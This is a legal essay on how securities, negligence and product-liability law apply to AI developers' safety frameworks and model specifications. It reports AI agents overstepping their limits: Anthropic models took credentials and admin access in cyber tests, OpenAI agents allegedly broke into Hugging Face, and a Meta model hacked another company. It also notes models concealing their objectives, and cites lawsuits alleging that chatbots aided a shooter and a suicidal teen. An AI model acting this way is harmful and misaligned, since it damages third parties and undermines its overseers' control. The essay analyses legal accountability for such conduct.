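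Anthropic avoided Facebook's mistake with its best-known incidents. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

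Three passages from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) show roughly where a court would draw the line:

| Statement | Actionable if wrong? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's legal form is "consistent with our commitment to" AI safety and responsibility | Probably not | No event could prove it false, as with the codes at HP and Cigna |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the directors who will form a majority of the board | Probably | The company's charter either gives the Trust this power or does not, and investors care who controls the board |
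| Anthropic found no evidence that the four models tried to evade oversight | Probably | It reports the result of an investigation, and the company's records could contradict it |

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these statements was false. Whether the statement about the Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, is misleading also depends on context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic disclosed on the filing's cover that the founders' shares carry 50.1% of the general vote, and it described the rest of the structure inside. If it had advertised the Trust's power but hidden the limit on that power, it would have told a half-truth.

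Sentences with "may" are harder to sort. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If its researchers had already measured a decline, the word "may" would create the same problem as in *Facebook*. Anthropic's best defense would be that it had disclosed the cause in the same passage.

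In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic added the sentence most closely tied to its safety framework, which said that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo writes that extra safety rules would apply at that point. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect, about two weeks later. If Anthropic had already met the definition by then, the sentence would have described a present fact as a future possibility. Anthropic could reply that applying the definition takes judgement, so the sentence was a statement of opinion. An investor would also have trouble proving harm, since news that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research might well raise the share price.

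Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's filing plays down the danger of AI and mentions existential risk only briefly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put it at more than 10% within a decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A legal claim that Anthropic should have included these estimates in the filing would probably fail, because they are opinions, anyone could read them in the press, and the filing already contains the warning they support.

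Anthropic's statements elsewhere are subject only to Rule 10b-5. The phrase "strongest safeguards" in City AM's headline is close to puffery. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is more exposed to a claim. In February the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards, that was at least as good as the combined efforts of all the outside testers in its rewards programme. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. If it had failed, investors would have had little to sue over, not least because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) treats such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. But in October Anthropic announced that it had completed the goal, which is a statement of fact that its test results can confirm or contradict.

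### SpaceX and OpenAI

A false statement about xAI's models in SpaceX's registration statement would face the same legal tests, but investors may find it harder to get a court to apply them. SpaceX's terms send shareholder disputes to arbitration and a Texas business court and forbid class actions, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover a small loss on a few shares, so a ban on class actions can end most claims. Lawyers expect investors to challenge the terms, and warn that if the terms survive, SpaceX could face more separate arbitrations than it can manage.

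Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lawyers working on its own listing, but the company does not appear to have published a registration statement as of early December. When it does, it will have to be careful not to say that something "could" happen if it already has. If OpenAI lost control of agents as often as California alleges, a warning that agents could escape during testing, with no mention of those episodes, would closely resemble Facebook's warning.

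### No judgment so far

No securities case over a frontier developer's safety statements appears to have reached judgment, and none appears to have been filed over Anthropic's offering. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors, after OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid". The SEC does not appear to have brought a case.

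The SEC has acted against "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. Neither case concerned the safety of the technology. Safety was at issue in a proposed class action by Tesla shareholders, who alleged that the company had overstated the safety and abilities of its self-driving software. A federal judge in California dismissed that case later in 2024.

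### What investors can recover

Section 11 compensates investors for the fall in their shares' value, measured from the purchase price or the offering price, whichever is lower. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). An investor who bought at the opening price and sued over a false safety statement when the shares were worth $70 could recover at most $13 a share under Section 11, despite losing $41.50. If the shares never fell below $83, the investor would recover nothing. Rule 10b-5 has no such ceiling, but the investor would have to prove intent and show how much of the loss came from the false statement.

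Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its $81.3 billion offering, so a loss of $13 on every share would total nearly $13 billion. The actual damages would be lower because Anthropic could subtract any part of the price drop that had other causes, but they would still be a far greater threat than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

None of that money would go to people harmed by a model. If an Anthropic agent broke into a hospital's computers, shareholders could sue over what the company had told them about its controls, but the hospital and its patients could not unless they also owned shares. The shareholders' claim would also depend on deception, so they would have no claim if Anthropic had described the danger accurately beforehand, however bad the attack.

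Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The objection is a little unfair to Anthropic's lawyers, since SEC rules require companies to disclose the risks of the investment, but it is accurate about securities law. Injured people outside the company have to turn to tort law.

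## Safety frameworks as evidence of negligence or due care

Negligence is the usual claim when someone is injured by accident, and it doesn't require an AI statute. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects tort law to be the main way of governing frontier AI development until governments regulate it more heavily before harm occurs, and supports using negligence for this purpose, with qualifications.

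A safety framework can be evidence on every element of negligence, but it is not conclusive on any of them. It helps a claimant most in proving that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that has published a plan to stop its models from escaping a test environment cannot easily argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

### Duty, and the Florida State University case

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code generally makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Judges can make exceptions, weighing foreseeability among other factors. The general rule fits a developer whose own agents break into a stranger's computers fairly well, because the developer chose to run the agents.

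Duty is harder to establish when a user commits the crime. American courts generally impose no duty to protect someone from a third person's violence unless the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist's relationship with a dangerous patient could create a duty to protect the patient's intended victim.

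OpenAI has raised a no-duty argument in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a case in federal court in Tallahassee. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people who died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on when and where he would find the most victims and on which gun and ammunition to use, Fortune (2026) reports. Joshi is suing Ikner and OpenAI, alleging that Ikner's questions to ChatGPT, taken together, gave reason to fear an attack, possibly at that university. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

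Florida courts consider foreseeability separately for duty and for causation. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that a duty arises when a defendant's conduct creates a general, foreseeable zone of risk. The details of the particular accident matter only when the court considers causation. So OpenAI's ignorance of Ikner's plan may help it more on causation than on duty. Its better argument on duty is that, at most, it failed to warn people about someone else's crime. Joshi can reply that OpenAI did more than fail to warn, because its product answered Ikner's questions.

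In her complaint, Joshi also argues that OpenAI's founders created the nonprofit on the premise that its models needed strong guardrails to keep them from threatening humanity, CyberScoop reports. That is weak evidence here, because a general fear for humanity does little to show whether OpenAI should have noticed one dangerous student. The Preparedness Framework would not help her much either, because it covers harm on a far larger scale. A published rule on how ChatGPT should answer questions about shooting people would help her far more.

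The two sides also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December.

### What the rest of the industry does

A court decides whether a company breached its duty by comparing the company's conduct with the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a reasonable company in the circumstances. Either side can offer industry custom as evidence of that standard.

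The leading case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews had missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, still held the owners of these tugs liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

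The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, states the same rule. Following a custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

An AI developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors also skipped a test. A claimant can use the frameworks of a few strict companies against the rest. If one developer already has outsiders attack its test environments, a competitor will struggle to argue that this is impossible, just as the tug owners struggled to explain why they had no radios when another line did. Stelling and colleagues' comparison of 12 frameworks could help a claimant, since it shows how far most fall short of the best existing practice.

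A safety framework records what a company promised to do, so it can't by itself prove an industry custom, which depends on what companies actually do. To prove that developers customarily run a particular test, a claimant needs system cards, testimony or internal records showing that they run it. Custom may also be hard to establish in an industry with so few companies, whose methods change every few months.

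### A company's own rules

The *Restatement* generally favours letting the jury hear that a developer broke a rule that only it had adopted. The rule may show that the company knew of a danger and had a practical way to reduce it. But the rule does not replace the ordinary standard of care, because a careful company may have promised more than the law requires.

California's leading authority is *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a fatal collision with a police car on an emergency call. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to keep the police department's training bulletins on emergency driving from the jury. The court explained that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires, but a jury that finds a violation does not have to find negligence.

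New York law is less favorable to claimants. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a case about an injured operagoer, the state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. An AI developer sued in New York would therefore have a strong reason to argue that its framework is stricter than reasonable care requires. That argument may conflict with any earlier claim that its safeguards were the minimum a responsible company should have.

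Following a framework helps a company show due care, just as breaking it helps a claimant show negligence, but compliance usually carries less weight. A jury may give a company little credit for meeting a standard it chose itself. The evidence is stronger if the framework matches what the industry's more careful companies do, or if independent experts found it adequate.

### A skipped test, in numbers

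Hand later gave a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Judges rarely give juries the formula, but it's useful for seeing how much a broken promise proves.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside team will try to break out of every new training environment before any agents run in it. The developer is behind schedule and skips the test. An agent escapes and switches off the refrigeration at a drug distributor, spoiling $500 million of medicine.

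If the chance of such an escape without the test was 2%, the expected loss was 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. The test would have cost $1 million and the delay another $2 million, so B is $3 million. But the test would not have caught every flaw, so the right comparison is between B and the part of the expected loss that the test would have removed.

| Share of such escapes the test would prevent | Expected loss avoided | Negligent to skip it? | Did skipping it cause the loss? |
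|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6 million | Yes, since $6 million exceeds $3 million | Probably, since the test would more likely than not have prevented it |
| 40% | $4 million | Yes, since $4 million exceeds $3 million | Probably not, since the escape would more likely than not have happened anyway |
| 20% | $2 million | No, since $2 million is less than $3 million | Probably not |

The developer broke the same promise in every row, but the distributor probably wins only in the first.

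The promise is still evidence of the test's cost and usefulness, because the developer presumably thought the test was affordable and likely to find something when it adopted the rule. If the developer now argues that the test was expensive and useless, the distributor's lawyers will ask why it promised to run it. The developer might have a good answer, for instance that an automated check had since replaced the outside team.

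The probability is usually the hardest number to prove, because serious escapes have been rare. OpenAI's record may make it easier. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state's complaint lists earlier episodes involving the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and describes agents gaining administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. If the state proves these allegations, an expert could estimate how often agents escape, though not how often an escape does $500 million of damage.

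Very rare disasters can also change the result. Adding a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe to the example raises the expected loss by $10 million. A test that prevents only 20% of escapes would then avoid $4 million of expected loss, more than its $3 million cost. But nobody can measure a 1-in-10,000 chance of something that has never happened. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, skipping the test would be reasonable again. A developer's own published estimate of such a risk would therefore be valuable evidence for a claimant.

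### Causation and harm

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's Supreme Court adopted this test for negligence in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. The test usually includes asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. A framework can help answer that question if it explains what each safeguard was supposed to prevent. Test results can help more, because they may show whether the safeguard worked when the company did use it.

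The broken promise must also concern the danger that caused the injury. If a developer skips a promised bioweapons test and its model then damages a factory's computers, the skipped test is almost irrelevant to the factory's negligence claim.

Negligence law readily compensates physical injury and property damage, but it often refuses to compensate purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak lost customers when residents moved away. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover this income in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Many victims of a cyberattack would face the same objection. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, but a court would have to decide whether the attack damaged property or only caused expense. A safety framework cannot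 help answer that question, even if it shows that the company clearly foresaw the attack.

### Taking on a protective task

A company that had no duty to protect someone can acquire one by starting to do so. Negligent undertaking is liability for carelessly performing a protective task that one had no prior duty to take on. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which California courts follow on this point, the defendant must have undertaken services for another that it should have recognised as necessary to protect third persons. A third person who suffers physical harm must then show one of the following:

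- the defendant's carelessness increased the risk
- the defendant had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the injured person
- the harm happened because the other party or the injured person relied on the undertaking.

Safety frameworks don't fit easily within the law of negligent undertaking, because a developer that tests its own models is not obviously performing a service for anybody else. The risk must also be higher than it would have been without any undertaking, but when a company promises a test and never runs it, outsiders are usually in the same danger as if it had promised nothing. Few injured people will have relied on the framework, since most will never have read it.

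The wording and date of a company's statement also affect its value as evidence. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats of serious violence to the police, which is not a firm promise to do so. The statement also came four months after the Florida State University shooting, so nobody could have relied on it when the shooting happened.

The theory works better for a specific arrangement. Suppose a developer tells a hospital that it will send an alert whenever one of its agents accesses the hospital's systems. The hospital cancels its own monitoring service, the developer lets the alerts fail, and an agent disables equipment that a patient needs. The patient could cite both the hospital's reliance on the alerts and an increased risk.

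Outside evaluators may also face negligence claims. Meta said that one of its models hacked another company after Irregular, which tests the cybersecurity of Meta's models, misconfigured a test and gave the model internet access, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If Meta's account is right, an injured third party could argue that Irregular undertook a protective service for Meta and performed it in a way that increased the danger. The third party would still need to prove that Irregular was careless and that the third party suffered physical harm.

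California's courts apply these limits strictly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical because it had researched the safety of silicone for the company that made the implants. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical without a trial because the research had taken place years earlier and was not a promise to ensure the implants were safe.

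### Could a breach of SB 53 prove negligence?

Sometimes a claimant can use a broken statute in place of separate proof that the defendant was careless. Lawyers call this negligence per se. In California it works as a presumption of negligence under section 669 of the Evidence Code, which applies if:

1. the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation
2. the violation caused death or injury to a person or property
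3. the statute was designed to prevent that kind of event
4. the injured person belonged to the group it was designed to protect.

A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian satisfies all four. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its own framework also violates a statute, so every broken framework might seem to be the same sort of case.

The third condition is probably the biggest obstacle. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, and the $500 million of spoiled medicine would fall short of its $1 billion threshold for property damage. The distributor could argue that the Legislature wanted to prevent the kind of conduct that leads to catastrophes, however much damage it does in a given case. The developer would reply that the Legislature deliberately excluded smaller accidents.

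The first condition raises a different problem because SB 53 leaves each developer to write its own rules, whereas a red light means the same thing for every driver. A judge may hesitate to presume negligence from a breach of a private document that no legislator approved, especially when careful companies would then face more liability than companies with vague frameworks. The claimant can answer that the Act itself imposes the duty to comply.

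The second condition rules out most paperwork violations. A developer that publishes a transparency report late has broken the law, but the delay is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and a developer would cite this as a sign that the Legislature did not want private lawsuits. That limit does not by itself defeat the presumption of negligence under section 669, because the injured person is suing for negligence and using the Act only as proof. The Act also expressly preserves remedies under other laws. But California courts generally expect the claimant to establish a duty of care from another source, so section 669 would not help a claimant who cannot show one.

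Even if the presumption applies, the company can rebut it by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that it followed a sensible reading of an unclear table. No court appears to have decided whether a violation of SB 53 can create the presumption. If a judge rejected the presumption, the claimant could still offer the company's violation of its framework as ordinary evidence of negligence under *Dillenbeck*.

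### The class action over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and Gerstein Harrow filed their suit against OpenAI on 29 September 2026. They argue that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). Duball describes the case as a class action, a suit on behalf of many people in the same position. A judge would have to certify the class before the claimants could represent everyone in it.

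The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, a computer-crime statute, rather than on negligence. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

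Section 502 partly avoids the difficulty with financial loss, because victims can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged their systems. But only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue, and only after suffering damage or loss. Hugging Face would be the obvious claimant, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. LASST therefore has to show that it, or the people it represents, had an interest in those systems.

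LASST must also prove knowledge, which is harder to prove than carelessness. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. The Preparedness Framework is useful evidence that OpenAI knew a model with hacking skills might escape its containment, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking into a particular company. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If that is true, a negligence claim would fit the facts better, though the claimant would still have to show a kind of harm that negligence law compensates.

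OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming the agents. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316, has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule also applies to negligence claims.

The rule only stops a developer from avoiding responsibility by blaming the agent. The developer can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that others share the blame, including a victim with poor security. It can also argue that it took every reasonable precaution and the agent found a flaw nobody knew about. Experts told the Independent Tribune that unforeseeability is likely to become a weaker defence as more companies report escapes. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the merits of LASST's suit, so its claims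 remain allegations.

### Compliance as a shield

Following a statute does not normally protect a company from a negligence claim. The *Restatement* treats compliance as evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. A developer that fully complies with SB 53 can therefore still lose a negligence case. Changing that requires a legislature to create a safe harbour.

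Under a 2018 Ohio statute, a business has a defence to tort claims that inadequate security caused a data breach if its cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard. One such standard is the voluntary cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The statute therefore gives a voluntary document legal force, although the business still has to prove in court that it followed the framework.

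NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework describes how organisations can identify, measure and reduce the risks of AI. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it substantially complies with the framework's supplement on generative AI, or with another recognised framework, and discovers its own violation through an internal review. The defence covers only violations of the Act, which bans a short list of practices, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves, and which only the state's attorney general can enforce. It does not protect a company from an injured person's negligence claim, although people sometimes describe it as a safe harbour for anyone who follows NIST.

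Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. It covered discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and it too left enforcement to the attorney general. The legislature postponed the Act to June 2026, then appears to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The replacement does not appear to keep the NIST defence. So neither state now gives frontier developers a defence against tort claims for following the NIST framework, and a company's own safety framework would be unlikely to count as a recognised framework anyway.

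Some legislators have proposed giving AI developers legal protection in return for certification or disclosure. An early version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models an advantage in defending against claims for personal injury or property damage. At the federal level, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers from some claims over the use of AI by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published documents including a model card and a model specification. Neither bill appears to have become law.

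Supporters of certification argue that developers would accept stricter outside checks in return for some legal certainty. They have a point, since a developer today can spend heavily on safety and still not know what a jury will consider enough. But certification would work only if the certifiers were strict, and companies that can choose their certifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one. A bad certificate would make it harder for injured people to recover compensation for harm the certifier missed.

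A safe harbour also weakens the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, under which a court can hold that a whole industry should have adopted a new precaution. If a certificate protects a developer until it expires, the developer has less reason to adopt a better test that appears before then. A legislature could reduce this problem by making certificates short, withdrawing protection from companies that hide incidents, or giving certified companies only a presumption of reasonable care that an injured person could rebut.

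## Model specifications in product liability

Someone hurt by a model can also sue on the ground that the product was defective. California manufacturers have been strictly liable for defective products since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A model specification may be better evidence in such a case than a safety framework, because it describes how the product should behave in use.

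American law recognises three kinds of defect.

| Kind of defect | What makes the product defective | What a specification could help prove |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | It departs from its intended design | What the developer intended |
| Design | The design itself is unreasonably dangerous | That a safer rule was feasible, if an earlier version contained one |
| Warning | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger | What the developer knew about the model's limits |

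A specification might also contain an express warranty, a promise about a product that the buyer can enforce even if the product has none of these defects.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Courts developed strict product liability in cases about physical objects such as cars and power tools. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia sued its publisher. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. A chatbot is hard to classify because it is software that produces words.

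The best-known ruling on the question is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the order. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but she only declined to treat the output as speech at that stage. The ruling was on the pleadings, and no appeals court reviewed it because the defendants agreed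 to settle in January 2026.

Under the *Garcia* distinction, a claimant has a stronger case against the rule that led to a dangerous conversation than against the words the chatbot wrote. Instructing a chatbot to keep a suicidal user talking is a design choice, and so is omitting an automatic cut-off. A published specification helps the claimant because it puts some of those choices in writing.

The Florida ruling does not bind courts in California, where a large group of suits against OpenAI is pending. In 2023, judges there disagreed about how product liability law applies to social media. A Los Angeles judge dismissed product liability claims over addictive platforms but let negligence claims continue, while a federal judge in Oakland assessed the platforms feature by feature and allowed some product liability claims.

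More recently, OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit over a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. Nobody has yet proved that ChatGPT was defective, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would have classified AI systems as products, but it does not appear to have become law.

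### When a model departs from its specification

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court described a manufacturing defect as a difference from the manufacturer's intended result or from other supposedly identical units. A model specification looks like good evidence of the intended result. If it prohibits an action outright and the model does it, the claimant seems able to prove a defect without showing that anyone was careless.

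The claimant's best comparison is with *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), in which a bottle burst in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion for the strict liability that California later adopted. A bottler knows that a few bottles in every million will burst, but it still has to pay when one does. By the same reasoning, a developer should not escape liability just because its model rarely breaks a rule.

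A defective bottle differs physically from a good one, but a model has the same weights when it gives a dangerous answer as when it gives a safe one. A language model usually chooses each word with some randomness, so it can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. The developer can therefore argue that an occasional bad answer is a property of the design, which is the same for every user.

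Specifications also describe aims. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) explains that models "are not explicitly programmed" but learn from data. The company planned to give the Model Spec to researchers and trainers as guidelines, and said in the first draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form". A claimant can answer that a blueprint is an aim too, but a manufacturer tries to catch the units that don't match the blueprint, whereas a developer releases a model knowing that it will sometimes break the specification.

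Suppose a specification says a model must never recommend a dangerous combination of medicines. The system card reports that the model did so in 0.2% of test conversations about medicines. Users have 5 million such conversations a year, so the developer should expect 10,000 dangerous answers a year. One of these answers leads to a user being poisoned.

If the intended result is what the specification means by "never", the answer was a defect and the published failure rate does not excuse it. If the intended result is a model that fails 0.2% of the time, the product performed as intended, and the user would have to argue that the design was defective because 0.2% was too high.

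If the model fails more often than the developer stated, the user could show a departure from the developer's own figure, but would still have to prove that this departure caused the injury.

| True failure rate | Dangerous answers a year | Answers above the stated rate | Share of all dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3% | 15,000 | 5,000 | 33% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 80% |

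Failures beyond the stated rate are the majority only if the true rate is more than double the stated one. The injury was therefore probably one of these extra failures if the true rate was 1%, but probably not if it was 0.3%, unless the user had other evidence. The Ninth Circuit used similar arithmetic in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), when it applied California law and required evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

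How often a model follows its specification can be measured, but the result is open to dispute. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* came with prompts for testing how well models follow the document. *SpecEval* (2025) tests several companies' models against their own specifications, using other models as judges. A defendant would question whether the judging model had applied the rule correctly.

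Courts would probably treat most departures from a specification as design defects. A manufacturing-defect claim is stronger when the developer has published a specific failure rate and the model fails much more often, or when a faulty update reaches only some users.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The most detailed attempt to use a model specification in a product case is the suit Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a note. The Raines plead defective design and failure to warn, both as strict liability and as negligence, but not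 a manufacturing defect or an express warranty.

The family amended their complaint in October 2025, adding their main allegations about the Model Spec. They argue that OpenAI twice weakened its written rules on suicide to keep users engaged.

| Version | Wording the family cites | What the family concludes | What else the text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | Answer requests for inappropriate content with "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide | The self-harm category covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it |
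| Model Spec of 8 May 2024 | "The assistant should not change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI replaced refusal with engagement | A rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |
| Model Spec of 12 February 2025 | The assistant "should never change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI now treated suicide only as a topic for extra care | The same ban, under its own heading |

The archived texts support the family's claim about the instruction to keep talking, which became firmer in 2025. They give less support to the complaint's account of the earlier rule, because the 2022 guidelines concerned requests for inappropriate content and do not clearly cover a teenager who confides that he is unhappy.

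The family also plays down the ban on encouraging self-harm in its complaint. The May draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) lists that ban among its rules, which users cannot override. The February version (2025) gives the ban "platform" authority, the highest level, but gives the instruction never to quit only "user" authority. Under that ranking the ban should take precedence, although the family calls the two instructions an unresolvable contradiction. Both versions include an example of a user asking about suicide methods, where the correct response is to decline and express concern.

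The family also alleges that the Spec forbade ChatGPT from asking users what they intended. In the February version, that instruction appears in a passage on illicit behaviour and applies only when nothing else prohibits the request.

If the conversations went as the family alleges, ChatGPT broke the Model Spec. This weakens the complaint's claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". A manufacturing claim would fit the Model Spec's text better, though it would face all the difficulties with randomness and aims. The design claim can still succeed, because the Model Spec's ranking of instructions does not show what the model learned. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o on many examples of staying in a painful conversation and few of ending one, the model might have learned the lower-ranked instruction better than the higher-ranked one. The family would need OpenAI's training records to prove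 this.

### An older rule as a safer design

A design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue both. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states instead require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

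An earlier specification can serve as that alternative. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that a refusal rule could not be written, because it had already written one. The family also alleges that OpenAI still used hard refusals for copyright requests and that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If true, these allegations are better evidence of feasibility than the old guidelines, because they concern technology that was working at the time.

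The complaint gives two dates for when OpenAI dropped the refusal rule, May 2024 in its narrative and February 2025 in its design claim, so it is unclear which version of the guidelines contained the alternative design. The family would also have to show that models under the old guidelines actually refused, and that a refusal would probably have prevented Adam's death.

OpenAI can argue that a flat refusal is bad for people in crisis, who may need somebody to listen and tell them where to get help. The family's own evidence partly supports this. In September 2025, clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to trusted people or a crisis line. Automatically giving this response and then ending the conversation would probably be a stronger alternative design than the 2022 rule, which called for the reply "I can't answer that".

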